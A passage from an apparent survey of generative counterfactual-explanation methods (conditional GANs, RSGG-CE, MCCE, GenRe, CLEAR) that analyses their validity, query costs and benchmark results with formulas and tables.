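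w_M H(f(x′), y′) + w_d ‖x − x′‖₁ + w_G log(1 − D(x′, y′)) + w_C ‖x − G(x′, f(x′), f(x), z)‖₁

where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the desired label, and the ws are weights. The w_d term keeps the counterfactual close to the original. The w_C term, called cycle consistency, sends the counterfactual back through the generator with the original prediction as the target and penalises any difference from the original record. This encourages the generator to preserve whatever the label does not require it to change, because it will need those details for the return trip.

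The discriminator also receives a label with each input: the classifier's prediction for a real record, or the desired label for a counterfactual. If the classifier labels a face "young, smiling" and the desired label is "old, smiling", the generator cannot fool the discriminator by returning the photograph unchanged, because a young face does not match the label "old". The method uses the classifier's predictions instead of true labels, which is appropriate for explaining what the classifier does, including its mistakes.

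Van Looveren and colleagues sorted CelebA faces into four classes by age and smile, generated 50,000 counterfactuals, and compared them with those of the Born Identity Network, an earlier adversarial generator. The new counterfactuals had a Fréchet distance of 5.76, against 96.56 for the Born Identity Network, which tended to give every face a similar smile. A larger adversarial network, trained for over six times as many steps to generate ordinary faces, had reached 4.54.

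The ECG test shows why the discriminator needs the label. The data were 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with heart failure, classed as normal or abnormal. Van Looveren and colleagues compared the generator with CFProto, the same prototype search that Nemirovsky and colleagues had used. They measured realism with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of data, so lower is better:

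| Method | All heartbeats | Labelled normal | Labelled abnormal | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional generator | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| CFProto | 0.027 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

CFProto looks slightly better when all the heartbeats are pooled, and it makes smaller changes. But its counterfactuals stay among heartbeats of the original class even though the classifier gives them the other label, so they are more like adversarial examples. A discriminator that ignores labels could accept them too, since an abnormal heartbeat is as real as a normal one.

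For the Adult income data, Van Looveren and colleagues used a network designed for tabular data and left out the cycle-consistency term. Their counterfactuals were again closer to real members of each class than those of DiCE or CFProto. For people predicted to have high incomes, the discrepancy was 0.015, compared with about 0.09 for the other two methods. Their counterfactuals changed 2.13 categorical features on average, fewer than CFProto's 4.95 but more than DiCE's 0.43.

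In the published examples, the counterfactuals change all ten low earners to married and give nine of them more than $7,000 in capital gains. One changes a 21-year-old school leaver into a married 59-year-old with a doctorate. The altered profiles plausibly resemble high earners in the data, but the advice is hard to follow and much the same for everyone. Van Looveren and colleagues plot requested against obtained predictions on Adult but do not give a validity rate.

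### Training without gradients

The conditional generator needs gradients through the classifier. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), all from the same group, remove that requirement in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the discriminator with a critic, a network that learns to predict whether a proposed counterfactual will get the desired label. The classifier labels each proposal, and the critic learns from a reward of 1 if the label matches the desired one and 0 otherwise. The critic is differentiable even if the classifier is not, so the generator can learn from the critic's gradient.

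The method relies on a pre-trained autoencoder to keep its counterfactuals realistic. The generator changes the applicant's latent code, the decoder turns the new code into a record, and a penalty applies if encoding that record gives a code different from the new one. Samoilescu and colleagues also store past proposals with their rewards, so the result of one query can be used in several training updates.

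Because no gradient has to pass through the classifier, the system can round and correct a record before querying the classifier. For example, it can round an age of 40.3 to 40 or restore a fixed feature to its original value. The classifier then labels exactly the record a user would receive. The generator also takes the user's limits as an input. In one example, a 40-year-old salesman accepts an age of up to 45 and any education up to a master's degree. The generator produces a counterfactual in which he has a master's degree and a white-collar job, and the classifier predicts a high income.

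### Treating a graph as a picture

Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo adapted CounteRGAN to graphs in 2023 under the name G-CounteRGAN. As they explain in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), the method treats the adjacency matrix as a black-and-white image, with white pixels for edges and black pixels for missing edges, and processes it with two-dimensional convolutions. A residual suits graphs well in principle, because adding 1 to an empty entry creates an edge and subtracting 1 from a filled entry removes one. The method can therefore make a tree cyclic or break a cycle.

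A convolution slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, over the image and applies the same weights everywhere. This works for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and a pen stroke looks the same in any corner. In an adjacency matrix, neighbouring entries only concern vertices with consecutive numbers, and the numbering is arbitrary. The three vertices in a line from the earlier example give the left-hand matrix below. Numbering the middle vertex first gives the right-hand one:

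    0 1 0        0 1 1
    1 0 1        1 0 0
    0 1 0        1 0 0

The pictures differ even though the graph is the same, and the effect is worse in a larger graph. If vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, a single filter can cover its six entries in one corner. If the triangle joins vertices 1, 14 and 28, no three-by-three window contains more than one of its entries. Deeper layers combine information from wider areas, but they have to learn each arrangement separately, and a graph with 28 vertices has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible numberings.

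Graph convolutions, which CLEAR also uses, avoid the problem because they operate along the edges and don't depend on how the nodes are numbered. RSGG-CE, the successor that Prado-Romero and colleagues introduce in the same paper, uses graph convolutions and keeps the residual. Prado-Romero and colleagues found that G-CounteRGAN tended to add edges until the graph was densely connected, and that it produced valid counterfactuals only about half the time.

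Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2025), in *Are Generative-Based Graph Counterfactual Explainers Worth It?*, compare G-CounteRGAN with other generative explainers and with search methods. They stress that a generative model, unlike hand-designed rules, can supply multiple counterfactuals by sampling.

### No change, or the same change for everyone

A residual generator can easily fool a discriminator that accepts any real record by outputting zero. The result, x + 0, is itself a real record, so no discriminator can tell it apart from the data, and the penalties on the size of the change are at their minimum. Nemirovsky and colleagues acknowledge that without the classifier term, the generator would learn to return its input.

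Their classifier term gives the generator the weakest training signal for the applicants furthest from approval. A neural classifier usually computes its probability s from a raw score, and the slope of log(1 − s) with respect to that score is −s. For an applicant with an approval probability of 1%, the slope is only −0.01, compared with −0.5 at the decision boundary. The cross-entropy −log s, which Van Looveren and colleagues use, has a slope of −(1 − s), or −0.99 for the same applicant. Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended the same substitution for the generator's adversarial loss, for the same reason.

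Giving the discriminator the desired label, or mainly examples from the target class, also discourages a zero residual. RSGG-CE uses the second method and adds the classifier's predictions on the generated graphs to the training objective.

The opposite failure is mode collapse, in which the generator returns almost the same record for every input. Nemirovsky and colleagues' ordinary adversarial network did this on the digits, drawing one particular 4 whatever it received. Such a network can still score well. On COMPAS, the ordinary network had the lowest reconstruction error of all the methods, at 0.57, compared with an average of 0.87 for real records. An autoencoder reconstructs typical records most easily, so a generator that always returns a typical person gets a low error.

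*Diversity in Stable GANs*, by Cobbinah, Nunoo-Mensah and colleagues, sorts the remedies for mode collapse into changes to the architecture, changes to the loss, regularisation, and combinations of these. Adding a residual G(x) to the input x is a change to the architecture. Because the output is x + G(x), two different applicants get different counterfactuals even if their residuals are identical. But identical residuals are still a problem, because a generator that adds £15,000 to every applicant's income has learned nothing about individual cases.

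Adding a cycle-consistency term to the loss has the same limit. If every face became the same face, the penalty would be high because the generator could not recover the originals. But the generator can easily reverse a uniform change by subtracting what it added. The Born Identity Network had a cycle-consistency term and still gave people similar smiles.

In *SCGAN*, Zhou, Islam and colleagues (2023) criticise CounteRGAN for slightly changing many features at once, which obscures the ones that matter. They wanted to explain predictions of how breast-cancer patients would respond to treatment, using 536 features. DiCE had been so slow on these data that they had previously cut the features to ten. SCGAN randomly switches off parts of the discriminator during training to encourage counterfactuals that change fewer features, and adds a loss term that pushes the generated counterfactuals apart.

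SCGAN also masks fixed features so that the generator cannot change them. In the diabetes test, Nemirovsky and colleagues instead restored the original values of age, number of pregnancies and family history after generation, and CounterNet does the same with its fixed features. Zhou and colleagues object that restoring these values can undo the change of label, as Zhang and colleagues also argued about CounterNet.

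### One input, one counterfactual

CounteRGAN computes its residual from x alone, so every run on the same applicant gives the same counterfactual. If that counterfactual is invalid, the user has no second candidate to check. With noise as an additional input, a generator can produce different candidates for the same applicant. *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation* (2021) trains a conditional adversarial network with a noise vector and an added counterfactual loss, then samples from the trained generator. Van Looveren and colleagues insert 20 random numbers into each block of their image generator. For heartbeats, they insert 64 at every time step.

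A noise input makes variety possible but doesn't guarantee it. Van Looveren and colleagues add the noise to improve training, and no term in their loss rewards different outputs for different draws. The distance term can even discourage variety, since it penalises every counterfactual that lies further from the original than necessary, and the generator can reduce this penalty by ignoring the noise. A term like SCGAN's, which rewards distance between counterfactuals, counteracts this. With Samoilescu and colleagues' generator, the user can also get different counterfactuals by changing the limits. If the user rules out a new degree, for instance, the generator has to propose something else.

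### Recent results

Adversarial generators are still used for medical images, where doctors want to see what a diseased scan would look like if it were healthy. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) treats this as unpaired image translation, so the network learns from separate collections of images without needing "before" and "after" scans of the same patient. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses two state-of-the-art baselines, the adversarial method GANterfactual and a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise.

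Some translation networks do not use a classifier. Sahatova and colleagues give the example of CX-GAN, which turns abnormal scans into normal ones. It needs no classifier queries, even in training, but its output shows how the two groups of scans differ, and a particular hospital's classifier may respond to other features.

C3LT, which learns to map latent codes of one class to codes of another, has the best recent validity figures of any adversarial method. In Sahatova and colleagues' tests, all of its counterfactuals were valid when the originals were five different digits, but only 65% were valid when the originals were all 1s. The method needs many networks because, according to *CounterFlow* (2026), it trains a separate autoencoder, adversarial network and mapping for each pair of classes, and ten digits make 90 ordered pairs.

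*CounterFlow* instead learns a continuous flow that carries an image from its own class to the target class, without a discriminator. It reached 99.6% validity on MNIST, and C3LT performed worst overall in the same comparison. Newer types of generator don't guarantee validity, though. FastDiME, a diffusion method that needs about 900 times as much computation per image as *CounterFlow*, reached the target class only 16% of the time.

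## Drawing several candidates and checking them with the classifier

A generator that often fails, as Mahajan and colleagues' did on four of Guo and colleagues' six data sets, can still be useful if it produces more than one candidate. Each new latent code gives a new candidate, and the bank can run them all through its classifier and discard any it would refuse. Checking five candidates takes five queries, whereas a latent search can take hundreds or thousands.

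C-CHVAE also draws candidates at random and checks them, but it draws them from all around the applicant's code, where most records may have the same label as the applicant. A generator that already targets the desired label should need far fewer draws.

### The chance that at least one candidate is valid

Suppose that each candidate for an applicant is valid with probability p, independently of the others. If the explainer returns k candidates without checking them, a share p of them will be valid on average, however large k is. If it checks them, it needs only one success, and the probability of that is:

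1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.53 and k = 5, all five candidates fail with probability 0.47⁵, or 0.023, so the explainer finds at least one valid counterfactual about 98% of the time. Without the checks, the applicant would receive an average of 2.65 valid and 2.35 invalid suggestions and could not tell them apart.

The number of draws needed grows quickly as p falls. A 99% chance of success takes 7 draws when p is 0.53, 21 when it is 0.2 and 90 when it is 0.05.

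The formula assumes that every applicant has the same p. Suppose instead that the generator always succeeds for 53% of applicants and always fails for the other 47%. The average validity is still 0.53, but the success rate stays at 53% however many draws are taken. An average validity score therefore cannot show whether more draws will help. CounteRGAN behaves this way because it has no noise input, so every draw for a given applicant returns the same counterfactual.

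Most generators probably lie between these extremes. If p varies between applicants, the success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all of them, which is never higher than the formula's value at the average p. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the success rate after k draws is k/(k + 1). Five draws then succeed for 83% of applicants, compared with 97% if everyone had a p of 0.5. Reaching 99% takes 99 draws instead of seven.

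An experiment by Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021), in *MCCE*, shows how much the chance of drawing a valid record can vary from person to person. They drew artificial records for 1,000 people in the Adult income data, using a version of their generator that did not target the desired label. About 25% of the records were valid and not duplicates. The table compares the share of people who got at least one valid record with the share the formula would predict if everyone had a 25% chance per draw.

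| Records drawn per person | People with a valid record | Prediction for equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.3% | 94.4% |
| 50 | 83.7% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 100% | over 99.9% |

After 1,000 draws, 26 people still had no valid record, so their chance per draw was probably well below 1%. With 5,000 draws, everyone had at least one.

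Reporting success at several values of k can reveal such differences. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives validity rates for its own method and two others at budgets of 100, 200 and 300 samples.

A failed batch is also weak evidence that no valid counterfactual exists. Even if p were 0.45, all five candidates would fail about 5% of the time. Ruling out a p of 0.01 with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row.

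Repeated draws help only if they differ. Mamun and colleagues count each distinct counterfactual once but divide by the total number generated, so five copies of the same valid counterfactual score 0.2 instead of 1. The lower score better reflects the applicant's options, since five copies offer only one.

### Stopping early or choosing the nearest

An explainer that needs only one valid counterfactual can stop as soon as it finds one. With p = 0.53 and a limit of five draws, this takes 1.84 queries on average. But the first valid candidate may be far from the applicant's record. An explainer that checks candidates in the order it draws them has to check all k to find the nearest valid one.

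The explainer can avoid this by generating all k candidates before making any queries. Measuring distance doesn't involve the classifier, so the explainer can sort the candidates by distance and query the nearest first. The first valid candidate it finds is then the nearest valid one. This may save only a few queries, because the nearest candidates are often the least likely to have crossed the decision boundary. With graphs, measuring distance can take a lot of computation, since it may require matching the vertices first.

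Offering a choice of counterfactuals also takes more draws, because at least two must be valid. With p = 0.53, five draws contain at least one valid candidate 98% of the time, but at least two only 85% of the time.

These checks count towards a method's reported queries. Prado-Romero and colleagues describe GRETEL, a software framework for testing graph explainers, in which the classifier's wrapper tracks every call.

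### RSGG-CE: checking a graph while building it

RSGG-CE, the successor to G-CounteRGAN, repeatedly checks a single candidate while building it. Its generator is a graph autoencoder, which uses graph convolutions to compute a code for each vertex. For each pair of vertices, the decoder takes the dot product of their codes and applies a hyperbolic tangent, which maps the result to a value between −1 and 1.

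The result is the residual for that pair, which the generator adds to the 0 or 1 in the original adjacency matrix. The sum is the probability of an edge in the counterfactual. If an edge exists and its residual is −0.7, the edge has a 30% chance of staying. If there is no edge and the residual is 0.2, there is a 20% chance that one is added. Sums above 1 have to count as a probability of 1, and sums below 0 as a probability of 0.

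Prado-Romero and colleagues train the generator on graphs of one class at a time. To learn to turn cyclic graphs into trees, the generator receives only cyclic graphs, while the discriminator receives real trees and the generator's output. A generated graph is included in the discriminator's part of the training objective only if the classifier no longer labels it cyclic. Turning trees into cyclic graphs requires training with the two classes swapped.

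Once trained, RSGG-CE builds a counterfactual as follows:

1. Run the generator once on the input graph to get new vertex features and a table of edge probabilities.
2. Divide the pairs of vertices into those that have an edge in the input and those that do not.
3. Start with a graph that has no edges.
4. Go through the existing edges and keep each one with its probability, without querying the classifier.
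5. Go through the absent edges and add each one with its probability. After each draw, whether or not it adds an edge, query the classifier on the graph so far.
6. If the label differs from that of the input, return this graph and stop.
7. If no absent edges are left, return the original graph.

The order of the steps favours small changes, because RSGG-CE considers removals first and stops adding edges as soon as the label flips. Returning the original in the last step is not misleading, provided the explainer reports it as a failure and leaves it out of any average distance.

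Each artificial graph in the tests has 28 vertices, so it has 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 possible edges. On average, about 28 are present and 350 are absent, so RSGG-CE can make up to about 350 checks, plus one query for the original label. It made about 122 on average and produced a valid counterfactual 88.5% of the time. A brain network with 116 vertices and 656 edges has about 6,000 absent edges, so a failed attempt would use about 6,000 queries.

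Each graph checked differs from the last by at most one edge, so the checks are not 350 independent attempts. Suppose the input is a tree with 27 edges, the first stage keeps them all, and each of the 351 absent edges has a 1% chance of being added. The first new edge creates a cycle. At least one new edge appears in 97% of attempts, and RSGG-CE makes about 97 queries on average before it stops.

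Nearly all of these queries are unnecessary, because when a draw adds no edge, the graph is unchanged and the classifier must return the same output. Querying only after a change would take two queries in this example, one for the graph left by the first stage and one after the first new edge.

RSGG-CE has a bigger problem with the opposite task, turning a cyclic graph into a tree. It has to break every cycle while it goes through the existing edges, because adding edges afterwards cannot break one. If a cycle survives and the classifier is accurate, all of the roughly 350 checks that follow will fail.

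It would be better to check the graph once after the first stage and, if a cycle remains, to draw the existing edges again. If each attempt breaks every cycle with probability 0.8, five attempts succeed more than 99.9% of the time and use five queries. This change would be consistent with the design by Prado-Romero and colleagues, which lets users replace the ordering step to suit their problem.

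Longer cycles are also easier to break, since removing any one edge is enough. If each edge survives with probability 0.7, a triangle stays intact 34% of the time, but a cycle of seven vertices only 8%. In graphs with 128 vertices and four cycles each, Prado-Romero and colleagues found that validity rose with cycle length and eventually reached 100%. Adding more triangles lowered validity slightly, while adding vertices without changing the cycles had no effect.

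Prado-Romero and colleagues argue that RSGG-CE does not need extensive access to the classifier, because users can sample several candidates from the generator. But their published algorithm builds only one graph and may query the classifier hundreds of times while doing so. They leave producing several candidates to future work.

### MCCE: draw a thousand records and filter them

MCCE (Monte Carlo sampling of valid and realistic counterfactual explanations) learns to generate tabular records with decision trees instead of an autoencoder or adversarial network. It draws many records for each person and filters them with the classifier.

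Aas (2026), one of its developers, argues that the most common methods ignore how features depend on each other and so produce unrealistic people, such as a 17-year-old widowed professor. MCCE generates one feature at a time, taking the earlier ones into account:

p(x₁, x₂, … | fixed, approved) = p(x₁ | fixed, approved) × p(x₂ | fixed, approved, x₁) × …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the features a person can change, "fixed" stands for those they cannot, and "approved" is the desired decision. The equation is exact, and the approximation comes from estimating each factor with a decision tree.

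Redelmeier and colleagues give the example of a 36-year-old woman with a salary of $68,000 who defaulted on a loan last year and has now been refused another. MCCE copies her age and sex and sets the decision to "approved". The first tree leads to a small group of training records that match these values, and MCCE takes the salary from one of them at random. The next tree also uses the new salary to find a group of records, and MCCE draws her default history from that group. MCCE repeats this 1,000 times.

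Each value therefore comes from a real record, but the combination of values is usually new. At most 1.1% of the counterfactuals that MCCE returned were exact copies of training records. Such copies could reveal a real customer's data, so Redelmeier and colleagues suggest deleting them where privacy matters.

MCCE learns from the classifier's own decisions, which requires one query for each training record. Unlike REVISE, it needs no gradients, so it can also explain random forests.

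To choose a counterfactual, MCCE removes the records that the classifier does not assign to the desired class. Of the rest, it keeps those with the fewest changed features, then picks the one with the smallest Gower distance from the original record. This distance is the average change across all features, where a numerical change counts as a share of the feature's range and a change of category counts as 1.

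For the woman in the example, one valid option is a salary of $80,000. Another is a salary of $72,000 without last year's default. MCCE would choose the first, because it changes one feature instead of two. The first also has the smaller Gower distance. If salaries span $200,000, the distance is 0.06/4 = 0.015 for the first and 1.02/4 = 0.255 for the second.

In the Adult test, telling the generator which decision to aim for raised the share of distinct, valid records from about 25% to 86%. Ten draws were then enough for 999 of the 1,000 people, and 50 were enough for everyone.

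The remaining draws help find a closer counterfactual. Going from ten to 1,000 draws reduced the average number of changed features from 3.98 to 2.70 and the total size of the changes from 1.59 to 0.56. Going to 25,000 draws took 25 times as many queries and reduced them only to 2.39 and 0.41. A good generator can thus produce a valid counterfactual in a few queries but still need many more to find a close one.

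MCCE could avoid many of these queries by ranking the records before it checks them. The ranking uses the number of changed features and the Gower distance, which don't depend on the classifier, so querying from the top until one record passes would give the same result. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that people with the same fixed features can share a set of records. If age and sex are fixed, all 36-year-old women can use the same 1,000 records and labels.

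With so many checks, the classifier's speed matters. MCCE took 15 seconds to explain 1,000 people with a small neural network as the classifier, and 36.5 seconds with a random forest of 200 trees. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the longer time to the forest's slower predictions.

### MCCE compared with latent searches

Redelmeier and colleagues compared MCCE with five methods that use variational autoencoders. The table shows two of them, C-CHVAE and REVISE, which, like MCCE, always returned valid records and left the fixed features unchanged whenever they found a counterfactual. The researchers sought counterfactuals for 200 people in German Credit and 1,000 in each of the other data sets.

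| Data set | Method | People with a counterfactual | Features changed | Total change | Seconds for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | MCCE | 100% | 2.70 | 0.56 | 15 |
| | C-CHVAE | 100% | 7.76 | 3.13 | 86 |
| | REVISE | 100% | 5.54 | 1.13 | 8,400 |
| Give Me Some Credit | MCCE | 100% | 4.52 | 0.61 | 20 |
| | C-CHVAE | 100% | 8.98 | 0.95 | 94 |
| | REVISE | 100% | 8.36 | 0.70 | 5,723 |
| German Credit | MCCE | 100% | 3.62 | 1.90 | 4 |
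| | C-CHVAE | 100% | 10.62 | 4.79 | 13 |
| | REVISE | 86% | 7.56 | 2.28 | 2,021 |
| FICO | MCCE | 100% | 12.67 | 1.95 | 15 |
| | C-CHVAE | 100% | 21.99 | 2.08 | 16 |
| | REVISE | 93% | 21.71 | 1.64 | 5,589 |

MCCE changed the fewest features on every data set and was always the fastest, even though it ran on a CPU and the competing methods could use a GPU. On FICO, REVISE made smaller total changes than MCCE but found no counterfactual for 7% of people.

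Part of MCCE's lead comes from the set-up. MCCE selects records by the number of changed features, so it should do well on that measure, whereas a decoder tends to alter every feature slightly. The autoencoders for C-CHVAE and REVISE were trained for only five passes through the data, the default in the software library. Better training might have made their reconstructions more accurate.

A counterfactual that changes few features is not always useful advice. For one unmarried 20-year-old, MCCE proposed a capital gain of $34,095, four more working hours a week and a different census weight. The census weight is a statistical estimate of how many people a record represents, so nobody can change their own. REVISE also changed the census weight, along with his race to white, his marital status to married and his working hours to 68 a week.

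Redelmeier and colleagues tested realism by training a random forest to distinguish generated records from real ones. The forest was right 56% to 63% of the time, depending on the data set, compared with 50% for guessing. But they tested the records MCCE generates before it filters them. The counterfactuals it returns are those closest to refused applicants, and may be less typical of approved customers than the generated records as a whole.

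### GenRe: training a generator to be sampled

MCCE generates records consistent with an applicant's fixed features, then filters them to find one close to the rest of the applicant's data. GenRe, the model introduced in *From Search to Sampling*, learns to generate nearby alternatives directly from the applicant's whole record.

Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi designed GenRe for cases where the bank keeps its classifier hidden and outsiders have only examples of approved and refused applicants. GenRe first trains a stand-in classifier on these examples.

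The generator also needs counterfactuals to learn from. Mahajan and colleagues had used its own output for this, but Garg and colleagues use real people instead. They pair each refused applicant x with an approved person x⁺, chosen at random with a probability proportional to:

exp(−λ C(x, x⁺))

where C is the sum of the absolute differences between their features, and λ is 5 in the main experiments. If two approved people lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.6, their weights are 0.37 and 0.05, so GenRe picks the nearer one 88% of the time. A larger λ favours close matches even more strongly. The distance is infinite if fixed features differ, which rules out such pairs. The stand-in classifier must also give the approved person a score above a set threshold, so GenRe does not learn from approvals that look like exceptions.

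A transformer, the type of network used in language models, is trained on these pairs. An encoder reads the refused applicant's record, and a decoder generates the counterfactual one feature at a time, taking into account those it has already generated. For each feature, the decoder outputs a probability for each of 50 intervals that cover the possible values.

Garg and colleagues prove that the pairs approach the ideal distribution as the number of approved examples grows, if the stand-in agrees with the true classifier on who should be approved. That distribution excludes invalid records and weighs closeness against how common a record is among approved people.

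To explain a new refusal, GenRe draws ten records and returns the one that the stand-in scores highest. This takes ten queries to the stand-in and none to the bank's classifier, so GenRe does not check whether the bank's classifier would approve the record it returns.

The ten draws probably differ very little, because in the main experiments Garg and colleagues sharpened the decoder's probabilities so strongly that an interval twice as likely as another became 1,024 times as likely. They do not report how well a single draw would have done, so it is unclear how much the selection step helped.

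### Checking with the wrong classifier

Garg and colleagues evaluated the counterfactuals with a random forest that no method could query. The methods instead used a stand-in, a neural network that matched the forest's labels on 70% to 77% of records. GenRe was compared with several searches, including C-CHVAE and CRUDS, a latent search whose autoencoder takes the class into account. The share of inliers is the share of counterfactuals that an outlier detector accepted as typical, and cost is the distance C from the original.

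| Data set | Method | Validity | Inliers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | GenRe | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| | CRUDS | 1.00 | 0.96 | 3.17 |
| | C-CHVAE | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| COMPAS | GenRe | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| | CRUDS | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| | C-CHVAE | 1.00 | 0.07 | 3.03 |
| HELOC | GenRe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| | CRUDS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 4.30 |
| | C-CHVAE | 0.04 | 0.14 | 3.58 |

Counterfactuals from GenRe and CRUDS were almost always valid, but GenRe's required much smaller changes. C-CHVAE did badly on Adult and HELOC even though it checks every candidate. In Redelmeier and colleagues' test on Adult, all of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were valid because it queried the same classifier that was used to evaluate them.

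The same problem affected Wachter and colleagues' search, which reached a validity of only 0.51 on Adult and 0.35 on HELOC. A search for the smallest change tends to stop just past the stand-in's decision boundary, where the true classifier may predict a different class. But this cannot fully explain C-CHVAE's score of 0.00. Its counterfactuals may have clustered in a region where the stand-in predicted the desired class and the forest did not.

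GenRe avoids most of these failures because it learns from people who had the desired label in the data and for whom the stand-in also predicts that label with high confidence. Garg and colleagues tested these two conditions using a simple lookup that returns the nearest suitable person in the training data. On the Adult dataset, validity was 0.72 when the lookup required only a confident score from the stand-in, and 0.85 when it also required the real label.

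They also tested whether a general-purpose generator could match GenRe if they drew enough samples. They trained a diffusion model only on the records of approved people, generated as many records as the original data set contained, and chose among them with the same distance weights. Validity was at least 0.99 on all three data sets. But about a fifth of the counterfactuals on Adult and COMPAS were outliers, compared with 2% to 3% for GenRe, and the diffusion model's counterfactuals required larger changes.

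The lookup came closer to GenRe's results. Garg and colleagues combined validity, the share of inliers and the size of the changes into a single score with a maximum of 2. GenRe scored clearly higher than the lookup on Adult (1.93 to 1.71), but the two were nearly equal on HELOC (1.90 to 1.88) and COMPAS (1.89 to 1.90). On COMPAS, the lookup achieved the same validity with smaller changes. The lookup needs no generator, but Redelmeier and colleagues reject such methods because every counterfactual they return is a real person's record.

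## How often unchecked counterfactuals are valid

An explainer that checks its candidates can report when it has failed, but if it returns them unchecked, the user has to rely on the generator's average success rate. Ma and colleagues measured a validity of 0.94 to 0.98 for CLEAR, their variational autoencoder for graphs. In later comparisons, its validity was close to 0.5 on some data, no better than chance with two labels. The gap comes partly from how CLEAR was trained in those comparisons and partly from a weakness in validity as a measure.

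### CLEAR in the GRETEL benchmark

For their survey, Prado-Romero and colleagues compared CLEAR with other explainers in the April 2023 version of GRETEL. They used three data sets:

- Tree-Cycles has 500 artificial graphs of 32 vertices, of which 263 are trees and 237 contain a cycle.
- ASD has 101 brain networks from autism research, each with 116 vertices and about 656 edges.
- BBBP has 2,039 molecules, with an average of 24 atoms and 26 bonds, and concerns whether they cross the blood–brain barrier.

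The results are averages from tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of a data set is used for testing after training on the other nine. Three of the explainers (CLEAR, MEG and CF²) need training but don't query the classifier afterwards. CF² looks for the part of a graph that accounts for its label, removes that part and returns the rest. A random explainer, which needs neither training nor queries, picks 5% of all pairs of vertices, deleting the edge between a pair if there is one and adding an edge if there isn't.

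The remaining methods query the classifier as they search. OBS and DDBS were designed for brain networks and MACCS for molecules. DCE searches the data set and returns the nearest graph with a different label. The table gives the validity of each method, with the average graph edit distance in brackets.

| Method | Queries after training | Tree-Cycles | ASD | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | no | 0.53 (80) | 0.47 (1,740) | 0.87 (27,056) |
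| CF² | no | 0.47 (32) | 0.46 (655) | 0.85 (26) |
| MEG | no | 0.53 (160) | did not finish | 0.51 (269) |
| Random edits | no | 0.55 (92) | 0.00 (618) | 0.85 (31) |
| OBS | yes | 0.96 (57) | 1.00 (10) | 0.00 (0) |
| DDBS | yes | 0.59 (72) | 1.00 (12) | did not finish |
| MACCS | yes | not applicable | not applicable | 0.40 (11) |
| DCE | yes | 1.00 (50) | 1.00 (1,012) | 1.00 (28) |

About half of CLEAR's counterfactuals were invalid on the first two data sets. On the molecules its validity was 0.87, but the edit distance was 27,056, and deleting every bond in an average molecule takes only 26 edits. Prado-Romero and colleagues had set CLEAR up for graphs of 269 vertices, which have 36,046 possible edges, so such an output differs from the original at about three quarters of the places where an edge could be. The classifier gives it a different label, so it counts as valid, but it isn't a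 molecule. *GnnX-Bench* (2023), another benchmark, reports a milder form of this problem across the field, with counterfactual explainers often breaking the structural rules of the domain and so failing to suggest anything feasible.

Random edits did as well as CLEAR on Tree-Cycles and nearly as well on the molecules, which they changed far less than CLEAR did. On the brain networks they never flipped the label, even when the researchers raised the share of edited pairs to 15%. Prado-Romero and colleagues' figures show that the trained methods had no clear lead over random edits on two of the three data sets. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that random edits beat the state of the art in most scenarios.

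The searches did better overall, but querying the classifier did not guarantee success. DCE always succeeded because it looked up the label of every graph in the data set, which took 501 queries on Tree-Cycles. On the same data set, OBS succeeded 96% of the time with about 149 queries, and DDBS succeeded 59% of the time with 1,343. MACCS made 1,221 queries per molecule and still failed 60% of the time. On molecules, OBS had an edit distance of zero, which means it returned the original each time and never changed the label.

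### When every output gets the same label

A validity of 0.53 could come from a generator that succeeds on slightly more than half the inputs in each class, or from one that always succeeds on one class and never on the other. Trees make up 52.6% of the Tree-Cycles data. If CLEAR turned every input into a graph with a cycle, every tree would get a valid counterfactual and no cyclic graph would, so overall validity would be 0.526.

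More generally, suppose that the classifier gives label A to a share π of the inputs and label B to the rest. If an output gets label B with probability q, regardless of which input it came from, then:

validity = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

When the classes are equally common, π is 0.5 and the validity is 0.5 for every value of q. For Tree-Cycles, the validity must lie between 0.474 and 0.526. A generator whose output doesn't depend on its input or the desired label can therefore still score about 0.5.

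The survey does not list the labels of the outputs, so this is an inference. For Tree-Cycles, though, the edit distances make another explanation unlikely. A tree with 32 vertices has 31 edges, and any graph with 32 vertices and at least 32 edges contains a cycle. The inputs have 31.5 edges on average, and CLEAR made about 80 edits. At most 31.5 of those can have been deletions, so at least 48 were additions, and the average output had at least 48 edges. Unless the outputs' edge counts varied enormously, nearly all of them contained a cycle. The same reasoning applies to MEG, which made 160 edits and also scored 0.53.

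The same applies to the random explainer. Editing 5% of the pairs adds about 23 edges and removes one or two, which is bound to create a cycle. The explainer scored 0.55, 0.51 and 0.58 with 5%, 10% and 15% of pairs edited. Testing every graph once would have given 0.526 in all three cases, so these scores may come from a smaller sample.

CF², by contrast, most likely deleted nearly every edge of nearly every graph, because its average edit distance almost equals the average number of edges in the data. Both are 31.54 on Tree-Cycles. The edit distance and edge count are 655.49 and 655.62 on the brain networks, and 25.72 and 25.95 on the molecules. A graph without edges has no cycles, so it is a valid counterfactual for the 47.4% of Tree-Cycles inputs that contain a cycle, and CF² scored 0.47. The close matches also indicate that the benchmark counts each edge once, which the argument about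 CLEAR relies on.

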